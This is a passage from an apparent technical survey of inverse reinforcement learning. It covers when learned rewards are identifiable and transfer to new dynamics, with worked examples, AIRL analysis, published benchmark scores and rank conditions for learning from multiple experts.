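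Cao and colleagues assume that the observer knows λ, γ, the source dynamics and the exact probability of every action in every state. The ambiguity therefore remains even with unlimited data. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers limited data, but its guarantees apply only to reconstructing one member of the feasible set, the least-squares representative, which may not be the true reward.

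Skalse and Abate find that when the reward can also depend on the next state, the feasible set for a soft-optimal expert contains every reward that shaping and redistribution can produce from the true one. The same is true for an expert who applies the exponential rule to ordinary optimal returns. All of these rewards rank policies in the same order as the true reward in the source environment, so the ambiguity is harmless there. An optimal expert reveals less, because even knowing all the optimal actions in every state is usually enough to infer only which policies are best, not how the others rank.

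Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the feasible set can be larger still if the expert faces a safety limit. Their example has one state with two actions, worth 0 and 2, and a rule that allows the second action at most 75 per cent of the time. With λ = 1, an unrestricted expert would choose the second action 88 per cent of the time, so the restricted expert chooses it exactly 75 per cent of the time. The restricted expert would do the same if that action were worth 3 or 300. An algorithm that ignores the rule would infer a difference of 1.1 between the actions instead of 2. If someone later lifted the rule, an agent trained on that inferred reward would still choose the second action only 75 per cent of the time.

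The entropy bonus also matters, because with some other bonuses an expert may never take a particular action. The reward for that action could then be arbitrarily low without changing the expert's behaviour.

### No guarantee for new dynamics or a new discount

Skalse and Abate prove that the ambiguity rules out any general guarantee of transfer. If the target dynamics differ from the source dynamics for even one state-action pair, there are two rewards that produce identical demonstrations in the source but have different optimal policies in the target. This holds for every model of the expert in which redistribution leaves behaviour unchanged, including all three standard ones.

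Suppose action a in state s has different next-state probabilities in the two environments. We can then always assign a number to each next state so that the numbers average 0 under the source probabilities and 1 under the target probabilities. If we add c times the next state's number to a feasible reward whenever the agent takes a in s, nothing changes in the source, but in the target the expected reward for taking a in s rises by c. A large enough positive c makes a the best action in s in the target, and a large enough negative c makes the agent avoid it.

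Even a tiny change in dynamics can cause this failure. Suppose an action leads to the intended cell 90 per cent of the time in the source environment and 89 per cent in the target, and otherwise to a neighbouring cell. Rewards of −1,000 for reaching the intended cell and 9,000 for reaching the neighbour average 0 in the source and 100 in the target.

A stronger version of the theorem shows how far apart two rewards in the feasible set can be. On Skalse and Abate's scale, the distance is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies in the target environment the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. The feasible set contains pairs whose distance is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1, however the expert behaves and however small the change in dynamics.

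These are worst-case results, and they depend on allowing payments that are very large compared with what is at stake. If all payments had to lie between −1 and 1, the change from 90 to 89 per cent could shift the average payment for the action by at most 0.02. Viano and colleagues' bound for reward transfer shrinks to zero as the two transition laws approach each other. The theorem doesn't contradict this bound, which applies only to rewards that are limited in size and depend only on the state. The theorem shows that no guarantee can cover every possible reward, but not that a typical learned reward will fail. Skalse and Abate suggest that a guarantee with high probability may be possible if the true reward is likely to be simple and the algorithm prefers simple rewards.

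They prove a similar result for a change in the discount factor, using shaping instead of redistribution. This result holds even if the dynamics stay the same, as long as the agent's actions affect where it goes. Shaping can move reward from one time to another, adjusting it for the discounting in between. If the discount factor changes, the adjustment is wrong, and the error grows with the amount of reward moved.

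In the three-state world, a candidate reward could give −81 for going left and then 10 per step in G. With γ = 0.9, going left is worth −81 + 90 = 9, the same as under the true reward. With γ = 0.89, the rewards in G are worth only 80.9 from S, so going left is worth about −0.1 and the agent goes right. Under the true reward, going left would still be worth 8.1.

The theorem about dynamics also matters when the environment doesn't change, because IRL algorithms often have to estimate the source dynamics. Skalse and Abate show that if an algorithm assumes even slightly wrong dynamics, it can't guarantee a reward with the right optimal policies in any environment, including the source. An error in λ, by contrast, only rescales the learned reward without changing the ranking of policies.

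### When transfer is exact

The theorem about new dynamics relies on redistribution, so it doesn't apply to rewards that depend only on the state and action. For these, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) found that the reward an IRL algorithm learns transfers exactly to every transition law in some neighbourhood of the source's, however small, if and only if every reward in the feasible set equals the true reward plus a constant. Exact transfer means that all rewards in the feasible set produce the same soft-optimal policy under each of those laws.

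Adding a constant to the true reward never changes the policy it produces. Conversely, any neighbourhood of transition laws contains two such that the only rewards producing the right policy under both are the true reward plus a constant. Exact transfer is therefore impossible when the class of rewards is unrestricted and there is more than one state, because shaping gives the set of rewards that explain the demonstrations one dimension per state, and constants account for only one of them.

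A reward can fail to transfer exactly and still lead to nearly the same behavior. Suppose each action in the three-state world leads to its usual exit with probability p and to the other exit otherwise. An agent then prefers left by u + (2p − 1)w. With p = 0.9, this is 7.2 under the true reward and 9 under the shaped reward in the table. Soft-optimal agents trained on either reward would almost always go left. The agent trained on the true reward would go right about once in 1,300 attempts, and the agent trained on the shaped reward about once in 8,100.

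Other rewards in the feasible set do much worse. One has u = −91, a large penalty for going left, and w = 100, a large reward in G. It fits the demonstrations, since −91 + 100 = 9. With p = 0.95, however, an agent trained on it prefers right by 1. Always going right earns 0.45, while always going left would earn 8.55. The damage from a modest change in dynamics therefore depends on which feasible reward the algorithm happens to return. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) relax the standard and count a reward as transferable if its regret in the target stays below a chosen margin.

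### Restricting the class of rewards

All of these negative results allow a wide range of rewards, and each has a way out if the range is narrower.

| Result | The reward may depend on | Assumption about the expert | What a narrower class must exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues: one expert leaves one unknown per state | State and action | Soft-optimal, with a fully known policy | Rewards that differ by shaping |
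| Skalse and Abate: no guarantee for new dynamics | State, action and next state | Redistribution doesn't change behaviour | Rewards that differ by redistribution |
| Skalse and Abate: no guarantee for a new discount | State, action and next state | Shaping doesn't change behaviour | Rewards that differ by shaping |
| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023): exact transfer needs the reward up to a constant | State and action | Maximises reward plus a bonus, such as entropy, that keeps every action possible | Rewards that differ by shaping, except for constants |

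In the three-state world, assuming that the reward depends only on the current state is enough. Choosing left then can't give more reward than choosing right, so u = 0 and w = 9, and an agent trained on this reward finds G after the exits swap. Demonstrations from the swapped world would also be enough, because they would reveal u − w. The next section covers the conditions on the dynamics that state-only rewards still need to transfer.

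Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a test for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. Write each feature as a column of numbers, one for each state-action pair, to form a matrix F. Let a second matrix U contain the columns whose combinations give every possible shaping term under the source dynamics. If there are no safety limits, the test is whether

rank[F, U] = rank F + rank U.

When this holds, no weighted sum of the features is a shaping term, and the feasible set contains only the true reward. A designer can run this test before collecting demonstrations, but must know the source dynamics.

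The three-state world passes if the only feature is one that equals 1 in G and 0 elsewhere, and the demonstrations then fix that feature's weight at 1. It fails if we add a second feature for choosing left, because a reward of 9 for choosing left combined with −1 for each step in G is a shaping term. In the six-cell maze, shaping terms take up six of the 30 dimensions, so any class with more than 24 independent features must contain a nonzero shaping term and therefore fail.

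A restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies it, and the demonstrations may not show whether it does. Suppose the expert in the three-state world doesn't care about G and just dislikes going right, so that the fine of 9 is its true reward. Its demonstrations would look the same. An algorithm that assumed a state-only reward would conclude that the expert wanted to reach G, and after the exits swapped, its agent would go right and incur the fine.

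## Rewards that depend only on the state

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) is the best-known method for learning a reward that depends only on the state. Fu, Luo and Levine introduced it in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, with transfer to new dynamics as a main aim. Like GAIL, it trains a policy against a classifier, but it builds the classifier around a reward function that remains after training.

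### The classifier and the reward inside it

In AIRL, the classifier's output D is the estimated probability that a step came from the expert (for GAIL, above, it was the probability that the step came from the learner). The basic form is

D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s)).

Here the classifier learns the function f, and the algorithm already has π(a|s), the learner's current probability of taking action a in state s. The learner's reward for a step is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s,a) − log π(a|s). The second term acts as an entropy bonus, so the learner behaves like a soft-optimal agent with λ = 1 whose reward is f.

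Once the learner matches the expert, the best classifier outputs one half everywhere, as in GAIL. But with this formula, the output is one half only when exp f(s,a) equals π(a|s), so f must equal the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. For a soft-optimal expert, this logarithm is the action's advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s). As the previous section explained, an agent trained on this reward repeats the expert's old policy.

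To avoid this, Fu and colleagues split f into two parts:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The function g is the reward used in the target environment. The terms with h have the form of potential shaping, so h can absorb shaping that would otherwise end up in g. Because g takes only the current state as input, it can't simply record which action the expert preferred.

In the three-state world, the basic form of AIRL returns a reward of −0.0001 for going left to the goal G and −9.0001 for going right to the dead end D. The split form can reproduce these numbers when g is the true reward (1 in G and 0 elsewhere) and h is the value of each state (9.0001 in S, 10 in G and 0 in D). For going right, the sum is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 9.0001, so the penalty comes entirely from h.

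Training proceeds as follows.

1. Run the current policy in the source environment and record its steps.
2. Adjust g and h so that the classifier better separates these steps from the expert's.
3. Improve the policy on the reward log D − log(1 − D), using any reinforcement learning algorithm.
4. Repeat until the policy matches the expert. Then keep g, and train a new policy on it in the target environment.

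A reward learned this way tends to fit only the behaviour of the most recent policy, which makes it hard to train a new policy on it from scratch. To reduce this problem, Fu and colleagues also train the classifier on steps from the previous 20 rounds.

Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward plus a constant if three conditions hold: the true reward depends only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic, and the states are linked in a sense explained below. With random transitions, the split can't be exact. Once the agent has chosen an action, the next state depends only on chance, so it carries no information about whether the learner or the expert acted. The best f would therefore ignore the next state, but γh(s′) varies with it. In this case, Fu and colleagues treat f as a single-sample estimate of the advantage.

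### When the states are linked

Fu and colleagues call a learned reward disentangled, with respect to the true reward and a set of dynamics, if both rewards have the same optimal policy under all dynamics in the set. Their first theorem (5.1) assumes that the true reward depends only on the state and that all states in the source environment are linked. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from some common state, or if a chain of such links connects them. Under these assumptions, if IRL finds a state-only reward with the same optimal policy as the true reward in the source environment, the learned reward is disentangled with respect to all dynamics.

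The proof starts from the fact that the learned and true rewards can differ only by a shaping term, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Since both rewards depend only on the current state, this difference must be the same whichever action the agent takes. Φ must therefore have the same value in every state the agent could reach in one step from s. Because links connect all the states, Φ has the same value everywhere, so the two rewards differ only by a constant.

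The six-cell maze meets the condition. From L2, for example, the agent can move to L1 or L3 or stay, which links those three cells, and similar links run through the gap to the other column. The three-state world doesn't meet it, because no state leads to S. AIRL could return a reward of 100 for S, with h(S) raised to compensate. The error would do no harm in the source or after the exits swap, since the agent leaves S after one step. But if "right" kept the agent in S, it would stay there forever. Giving the expert a "stay" action in the source would solve the problem, because AIRL could infer the reward for being in S from how often the expert stayed.

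A chessboard on which every action moves the agent to a neighbouring square also fails. The links join only squares of the same colour. The agent stands on a black square every second step whatever it does, so adding a bonus for black squares wouldn't change its behaviour. If the agent could stand still in the target environment, a large enough bonus would make it stop on a black square and ignore its goal.

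When transitions are random, linking all the states does not guarantee that Φ is constant, because only its average over the possible next states has to be the same for every action. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three linked states. From the middle state the agent moves to each of the three with probability one third, and it can never leave the other two. If these probabilities are the same for every action, all policies earn the same return, so demonstrations provide no information about the reward. The proof does work for random transitions under a stricter condition, which is that Φ must be constant whenever its average over next states is the same for every action in each state.

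### A condition based on matrix rank

Zhang and colleagues propose a different condition. Let P be the matrix of probabilities of moving from one state to another under the expert's policy, let n be the number of states, and let I be the identity matrix. They require P − I to have rank n − 1. In a follow-up, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this condition necessary and sufficient for recovering the reward up to a constant as γ approaches 1. (For any γ below 1, the corresponding matrix γP − I has rank n, so the condition makes sense only in the limit.)

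The rank is n − 1 exactly when the expert ends up moving within the same group of states wherever it starts. This condition is neither sufficient nor necessary for the demonstrations to determine the reward up to a constant. A soft-optimal expert on the chessboard meets it, because the expert can get from any square to any other, but the bonus for black squares remains undetermined. In the three-state world with a "stay" action, the demonstrations determine the reward up to a constant even though the expert can end up in either G or D, which violates the condition. The derivation is wrong because it averages over the expert's actions, which removes the information about a state-only reward that comes from comparing one action with another.

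Zhang, Zhou and Zhou also argue that the condition almost always holds in large environments. They model P as a random matrix in which every state can lead to every other in one step. In simulations with 900 and 2,500 states, exactly one singular value of P − I was zero and the rest were close to 1, which gives the required rank. They extend the theory to obstacles that affect only a few states. However, this kind of matrix is a poor model of a maze, because each cell in a maze leads only to its neighbours.

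### Tasks in which actions matter

Theorem 5.2 in *Learning Robust Rewards* is a converse, which states that a reward that is disentangled with respect to all dynamics must depend only on the state. The proof uses an example much like the three-state world with its exits swapped, where a reward attached to actions sends the agent to the wrong state.

The theorem needs the unstated assumption that the true reward depends only on the state. Suppose a robot's true reward includes a penalty for the energy each motor command uses. This reward depends on actions, but it is still disentangled with respect to itself, so the theorem as stated is false for this task. A state-only reward would omit the penalty, so the robot might waste energy in the target environment. Recovering a reward that depends on actions generally takes demonstrations from more than one environment, as the next section explains.

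A poor fit sometimes shows that restricting the reward to depend only on the state is wrong. In the six-cell maze, a state-only reward has six numbers to fit the 24 that describe a soft-optimal policy, so most policies don't correspond to any state-only reward. In the three-state world, however, a state-only reward perfectly fitted the behaviour of the expert who disliked going right, even though that reward was wrong.

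Fu and colleagues found that restricting the reward to the state can reduce performance even when the environment stays the same. They trained AIRL on 50 demonstrations per task and tested the resulting policies in the same environment. On a simulated half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, AIRL scored 1,840 when the reward could depend on actions and 892 when it could not, while the expert scored 1,811. The drop was smaller for the ant (from 1,239 to 1,089) and negligible for a swimming robot. The half-cheetah's score may have dropped because its true reward depends on its actions, but the experiment doesn't test this.

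### The original transfer tests

Fu and colleagues first tested transfer in problems with 16 states, four actions and randomly drawn transition probabilities. The true reward was 1 for acting in one particular state and 0 elsewhere. State-only AIRL recovered this reward, and after they drew new transition probabilities, a policy trained on the recovered reward did as well as one trained on the true reward. When the reward could depend on actions, AIRL recovered the advantage instead, and the resulting policy was only slightly better than choosing actions at random. This is their cleanest test because they could compute the best policy for each reward directly, without a reinforcement learning algorithm.

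The second test used the maze in which the way around the wall moves from left to right. State-only AIRL was the only method that consistently reached the goal in the target maze. Rewards that depended on actions led the agent along the old path, which the wall now blocked.

The third test was the ant with its two front legs disabled. The healthy ant ran sideways. The disabled ant, trained on the state-only reward, learned to turn and face forward, then crawl on its hind legs. It scored 130.3 under the true reward, averaged over five runs. A disabled ant trained directly on the true reward scored 315.5. The policy GAIL learned on the healthy ant scored −58.8 when run unchanged on the disabled one.

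The ant's 130.3 is therefore about halfway between the GAIL policy's score and the score from training on the true reward. But the GAIL policy was not retrained, so it is fairer to compare state-only AIRL with AIRL whose reward can depend on actions, since both retrain. Fu and colleagues report that the action-dependent version, like the other alternatives, failed to make the disabled ant move forward at all.

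Qureshi, Boots and Yip (2018), in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeated this comparison as a baseline for their own method. In the maze, where scores closer to zero are better, state-only AIRL scored −8.1 and the action-dependent version scored −19.3. On the disabled ant, the state-only version scored 175.5 and the action-dependent version 46.1. Restricting the reward to the state again made a large difference, but the action-dependent reward was not as useless on the ant as it had been in the original experiment.

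### Later attempts on the disabled ant

AIRL uses a shaping function h to keep shaping out of the reward, but other methods have done about as well without one. In *f-IRL*, Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) learn a state-only reward by matching how often the expert visits each state. Their method trains a soft-optimal policy on the current reward, compares its state frequencies with the expert's, and raises the reward along trajectories through states that the expert visits more often. They argue that the reward has to be stationary, meaning that a new policy trained on it from scratch should also behave like the expert.

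A learned reward can be tested in the source environment, before any change in dynamics, by using it to train a new policy from scratch. On the half-cheetah, policies trained this way on the f-IRL reward earned 102 per cent of the expert's return, while those trained on a reward from AIRL earned about −3 per cent. A reward that fails this test is likely to fail in the target environment too, for reasons unrelated to the dynamics.

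On the disabled ant, f-IRL scored 141.1, and a version of the classic algorithm for soft-optimal experts, also with a state-only reward, scored 145.5. Ni and colleagues could not reproduce AIRL's published performance on this test, so they used the published score of 130.3. The −29.9 they quote for the transferred GAIL policy is its score in the maze. An appendix reports 232.5 for f-IRL, but this is the best single run with up to 50 demonstrations, so it isn't comparable with the averages.

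They had replaced AIRL's original policy optimiser, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), with soft actor-critic (SAC), which stores old experience for reuse and adds an entropy bonus. Even in the source environment and after extensive tuning, this version received almost no reward on three of four standard robot tasks.

Samin Yeasar Arnob made the same substitution in *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and had more success with imitation. The best of the four versions tested used a state-only reward and trained the policy directly on g, without the −log π term. Using the learned reward, the agent solved the maze with the moved wall, though results varied widely between runs. It failed on the disabled ant. Arnob suggests that the leg lengths in the original experiment may have favoured AIRL. However, SAC scored 1,089 on the disabled ant when trained on the true reward,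 so the body itself did not cause the failure. The agent may also have failed because it started from its old policy instead of a new one, which Arnob notes limits exploration.

That score of 1,089 is more than three times the 315.5 that TRPO reached on the true reward, so 315.5 is far from the best that the disabled ant can do. Ni and colleagues trained their final policies with SAC but compared them with the TRPO figure. Their score of 141.1 is about 13 per cent of the 1,089 achieved with the true reward, although differences in training may account for some of the gap.

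| Disabled ant: what the agent used | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL policy, unchanged | −58.8 | Fu and colleagues |
| AIRL reward, state and action | 46.1 | Qureshi and colleagues |
| AIRL reward, state only | 130.3 | Fu and colleagues |
| AIRL reward, state only | 175.5 | Qureshi and colleagues |
| f-IRL reward, state only | 141.1 | Ni and colleagues |
| Classic soft-optimal IRL reward, state only | 145.5 | Ni and colleagues |
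| True reward, trained with TRPO | 315.5 | Fu and colleagues |
| True reward, trained with SAC | 1,089 | Arnob |

Some other results test AIRL's policies, though they appear to test its rewards. *oIRL* (2020) reports that AIRL scored −11.6 on an ant with legs twice as long, compared with 142.9 for training on the true reward, and 134.3 on an ant with one leg shortened, compared with 335.4. In these experiments, the policy learned in the source environment ran unchanged on the new body. The old gait can still earn 40 per cent of the true-reward score when one leg is shortened, but the experiments don't test whether the learned reward transfers.

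### The choice of policy optimiser

Zhang and colleagues argue that the poor later results come from using optimisers at stages they don't suit. They compared SAC with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which, like TRPO, learns only from the current policy's experience. Either could be used in the source environment, where AIRL learns the reward, and in the target environment, where a new policy trains on that reward.

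The five tests used the original maze, the original disabled ant, two mazes with more complicated layouts, and an ant with legs twice as long. Learning the reward with PPO and then training the new policy with SAC worked best overall, and nearly matched SAC trained on the true reward. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly whichever optimiser trained the new policy. Yet SAC imitated the expert better than PPO in the source environment, so good imitation did not indicate that the learned reward would transfer.

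Zhang and colleagues took the maze reward at six points between 4 and 5 million training steps and the ant reward at six points between 9 and 10 million. Transfer worked at all of them, so the result did not depend on stopping at one particular step. They found that AIRL was still learning the ant's reward after 4 million steps, so a shorter run could make the method look worse than it is.

The explanations are less convincing than the results. Zhang and colleagues first blamed SAC's entropy bonus. They derived an extra term in the learned reward, proportional to the average of log π over the expert's next actions. This term would tie the reward to the source dynamics. But their derivation assumes an expert who maximises reward with no entropy bonus. If each state has a single best action, such an expert takes it with probability 1, so the logarithm is 0 and the extra term disappears.

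In their follow-up, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou instead blame the reuse of old experience. An algorithm that learns from an earlier policy's actions may have to reweight them, and these weights make its updates noisier. But standard SAC doesn't use such weights, so their calculation doesn't apply to it directly. It is also unclear whether they transferred g alone, because the published algorithm trains the new policy on log D − log(1 − D), which still contains h and the source policy.

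### How much the restriction explains

Scores from Qureshi and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much removing actions from the reward helps. Replacing the unchanged GAIL policy with one retrained on an action-dependent AIRL reward raises the maze score from −29.9 to −19.3 and the ant score from −58.8 to 46.1. Removing actions from the reward raises them further, to −8.1 and 175.5. Removing actions therefore accounts for slightly more than half of the total improvement in each test, and retraining for most of the rest. This estimate combines scores from two papers. Removing actions would account for a larger share in the original experiments, where the action-dependent reward didn't get the ant moving.

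Restricting the reward to the state is not enough, because the algorithm must also learn the task. Fu and colleagues tested an older adversarial method, GAN-GCL, which classifies whole trajectories instead of single steps. In the maze, it scored −40.2 with an action-dependent reward and −41.8 with a state-only one, and the two versions also had similar scores on the ant. The method had already performed poorly in the source environment, so it had learned little that could transfer. The failures of AIRL with SAC also occurred with state-only rewards.

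A simpler reward function may also have helped in the original tests. Fu and colleagues made g linear in its inputs and used a neural network only for h. A linear reward suits a task such as running forward, where more speed is always better. But a linear reward can't be essential, since f-IRL did about as well on the ant with a neural network reward.

The choice of tasks matters more, because reaching a place and moving forward are both goals that a state-only reward can express. The maze and ant tasks therefore test the restriction where it is likely to be right. If the expert had also been saving energy or avoiding certain movements, a state-only reward would have left out part of the goal.

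## Demonstrations from several environments

A state-only reward transfers well only if the expert's true reward ignores actions. Demonstrations from a second environment can distinguish between possible rewards without that assumption. In the three-state world, a soft-optimal expert who goes left shows that u + w = 9, where u is the extra reward for choosing left and w is how much more valuable the goal G is than the dead end D. In the swapped world, where left leads to D and right to G, the same expert's preference for left is u − w. An expert who wants to reach G now goes right, so u − w = −9, and solving the two equations gives u = 0 and w = 9. An expert who merely dislikes going right still goes left, so u − w = 9, which gives u = 9 and w = 0.

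### Ambiguities that two environments share

In any environment, some changes to the reward do not affect a soft-optimal expert's behaviour. If the reward depends on the state and action, these changes are the shaping terms v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′), for any choice of the numbers v(s). They contain the transition probabilities, so they differ between environments. An observer with demonstrations from two environments can rule out any change that would alter the expert's behaviour in either one. Adding a constant to every reward alters behaviour in neither, so the observer can never rule it out.

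Cao and colleagues proved that two environments can determine the reward up to a constant, but they stated the requirement in a form that is hard to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into an equivalent test. Let U₁ and U₂ be the matrices whose columns combine to give every shaping term in the two environments, and let n be the number of states. Two soft-optimal experts with the same reward determine it up to a constant if and only if

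rank[U₁, U₂] = 2n − 1.

Each of the two matrices has n independent columns. Their combined rank is 2n minus the number of independent changes that the environments share. The environments always share the constant change, so the rank is at most 2n − 1.

Moving the gap in the six-cell maze does not satisfy the rank condition. The "stay" action works the same way in both mazes, so any shared change must use the same numbers v in both. The two places where the mazes differ add only the requirements v(L1) = v(R1) and v(L3) = v(R3). This leaves four of the six numbers free, so the rank is 8 instead of 11.

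This ambiguity can lead an agent to act badly in a third maze. Suppose the learned reward gives 18 for stepping into R2 from above or below, −1 for each further step there, and −19 for leaving upwards or downwards. Entering R2 from above or below and staying gives a return of 18 − 9 = 9, the same as under the true reward, and the expert's behaviour in both mazes fits this reward perfectly. But if the third maze's only gap is in the middle, between L2 and R2, the agent has to enter R2 from the side, which gives no reward. An optimal agent trained on this reward stays in the left-hand column and gets a true return of 0, when it could have got 9.

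Changing how slippery the floor is works better than moving the gap because it affects every move. Rolland and colleagues used an open grid of 100 cells in which the agent moves to a random neighbouring cell with some probability. The behaviour of experts facing probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2 was enough to determine the reward up to a constant. On Viano and colleagues' scale of distance between dynamics, this change in probability scores at most 0.4, while moving the gap scores 2, the maximum. How much the dynamics differ is therefore a poor guide to how much a second environment reveals about the reward.

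Two experts in one environment can also be enough if they discount the future differently and the observer knows both discount factors. Rolland and colleagues derive the condition for this, which is the same one that lets an observer recover a state-only reward from a single expert. The six-cell maze meets it, so one patient and one impatient expert in the original maze would determine the reward up to a constant, even though two experts in mazes with different gaps do not.

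The rank condition held in all 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and five actions. But when the dynamics are drawn at random, almost every action has different effects in the two environments. The result is therefore too optimistic for environments that differ by a wall or two, as the six-cell example shows.

### When the reward stays ambiguous but still transfers

Some ambiguities remain no matter how many environments the demonstrations come from. Suppose the state includes the weather, which the agent can't influence. A bonus for sunny days adds the same amount to every policy's return, so no demonstration could reveal it. Rolland and colleagues prove that expert demonstrations can never determine the reward up to a constant when the state includes a variable like this. The ambiguity is harmless as long as the agent can't influence the weather in the target environment either.

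They therefore give a weaker test for transfer to a particular target. A reward learned from two environments transfers exactly to a third if and only if every change to the reward that is undetectable in the first two is also undetectable in the third, so that demonstrations from an expert in the third would add no information about the reward. In the three-state world, for example, observing the swapped version still leaves the reward for being in S undetermined, so the learned reward transfers to a version with slippery exits but not to one where "right" keeps the agent in S.

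In a grid with 100 cells and four possible wind directions, Rolland and colleagues could not uniquely determine the reward, however many experts they observed. But after they had observed four experts, each with a different pattern of winds, any reward that fitted the demonstrations also gave the right policy under new patterns. They suspect that the number of experts needed depends on the number of wind directions.

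A model of a firm's investment decisions gave a similar result. Demonstrations from two experts, facing random productivity shocks of size 0.02 and 0.04, left much of the reward undetermined, with a rank of 552 against the required 799. The transfer test still passed for shocks of size 0.6. When Rolland and colleagues restricted the reward to a weighted sum of sales, capital and investment, the same demonstrations determined it exactly.

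Both tests require exact knowledge of the dynamics, because a tiny error in a matrix can change its rank. When the dynamics are estimated, Rolland and colleagues add a margin to the test. If each estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one, the second-smallest singular value of the combined matrix must exceed ε√(2|A|)γ, where |A| is the number of actions. With four actions and γ = 0.9, that is about 2.5ε.

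### A reward with its sign reversed

The rank condition also assumes that the observer knows the experts' policies exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) constructed an example in which small errors in the policies lead to the worst possible conclusion about the reward.

Both environments have two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, also numbered 0 and 1. The discount factor is 0.9, and the true reward is 1 for each step in state 1. In environment A, the agent's next state is 0 with probability 0.75, whichever action it takes. In environment B, this probability is 0.25, except that taking action 0 in state 0 raises it to 0.25 + β. The two environments together pass the rank test for every β above zero.

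Suppose an IRL algorithm returns the true reward with its sign reversed, −1 for each step in state 1. In environment A, actions have no effect, so a soft-optimal expert chooses at random under either reward. In environment B with β = 0.01, an expert in state 0 takes action 1 about 50.2 per cent of the time under the true reward and about 49.8 per cent under the reversed one. An observer would need roughly 200,000 choices from that state to distinguish the two experts reliably. With less data, each expert's choices look nearly optimal under the other's reward.

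The error becomes visible in an environment where actions matter. Suppose state 0 always leads to state 1, where the agent can stay or leave. An agent trained on the reversed reward leaves when it should stay. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour put its regret at about 4.81. Recomputing the example as printed gives 4.5, out of a possible 9.5, for an agent without an entropy bonus, and only about 1.1 for a soft-optimal agent with λ = 1. The published figure may therefore come from a slightly different set-up, but the reversal doesn't depend on it.

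Environments A and B leave almost the same reward changes undetected because the agent has almost no influence in either, even though one mostly leads to state 0 and the other mostly to state 1.

### Measuring how much two environments reveal

In the simplest case, unlimited data from each environment narrows the reward down to a line, and two nonparallel lines cross at a single point. With limited data, each line becomes a strip. Strips that cross at a right angle overlap in a small patch, but nearly parallel strips overlap in a long sliver, and the reversed reward lies far along it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no rank test with the angle between the lines.

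They use principal angles, which extend the angle between two lines to spaces with more dimensions. The first principal angle, θ₁, is the smallest angle between a direction in one set of undetectable changes and a direction in the other. The next, θ₂, is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to the pair that gave θ₁, and so on up to the largest, θ_max. θ₁ is always zero because both sets contain the constant, and the rank condition holds exactly when θ₂ is above zero. In the sign-reversal example, θ₂ shrinks in proportion to β. For the two six-cell mazes, the first four angles are all zero.

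Suppose an algorithm finds a reward under which each of two experts has regret of at most ε̂. Then a soft-optimal agent trained on that reward has, in any environment with the same states and actions,

regret ≤ ε̂ / [ησ sin²(θ₂/2)].

Here η measures how strongly the entropy bonus penalises a change in behaviour, and σ measures how visibly the expert's behaviour responds to a change in reward. When θ₂ is small, halving it quadruples the bound.

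With one expert, a guarantee is possible only near the source environment:

regret ≤ (2/η) × max{2ε̂/σ, D² sin² θ_max},

where D is the largest distance between two rewards the algorithm may return, and θ_max compares the source with the target. More data reduces the first term in the braces but not the second. A small θ_max is good for this bound, because the two environments then have nearly the same undetectable changes. A large θ₂ is good for the two-expert bound, because the experts then resolve each other's ambiguities. Like Viano and colleagues' bound, the one-expert bound limits the size of the reward (here through D), so it doesn't conflict with Skalse and Abate's theorem.

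Both bounds have constants too large to be useful in practice. For two environments the size of the six-cell maze, with rewards between −1 and 1, γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, the factor multiplying ε̂ in the two-expert bound is at least 10²³. This factor grows exponentially with the effective time horizon, 1/(1 − γ), and also grows as the expert becomes less random. Replacing the usual entropy with Tsallis entropy, a bonus that keeps rare actions somewhat more common, removes the exponential growth but leaves a factor above 10¹³. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that these are worst-case guarantees and leave open whether better constants are possible.

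They tested the angle itself in a grid of 36 cells where wind sometimes pushes the agent one step further. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind, and both winds had the same probability β of pushing the agent. The true reward was +1 or −1 for ten randomly chosen state-action pairs, and the algorithm could learn rewards that depended on both state and action. They then trained agents on the learned reward in two new environments. One had a constant south wind, and the other had no wind but rotated every action by a quarter turn, so that "up" moved the agent right.

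As β rose from 0.01 to 1, θ₂ rose too, the learned reward came closer to the true one, and regret fell in both new environments. The effect was stronger with rotated actions. When θ₂ was small, the learned reward depended heavily on the random numbers the algorithm started from. The datasets ranged from 1,000 to a million 100-step demonstrations per expert. The larger ones gave clearly better rewards, so this approach can need a lot of data even in a grid this small.

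### Choosing where the expert acts

A learner that can choose its environments should need fewer demonstrations. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies an agent that works for the same person on a series of tasks. Each task has its own reward, which the agent knows, such as one for parking a car. The person also has a reward that the agent doesn't know, such as one for courtesy to other drivers, which depends only on the state and applies to every task. The person acts optimally for the sum of the task's reward and the unknown reward.

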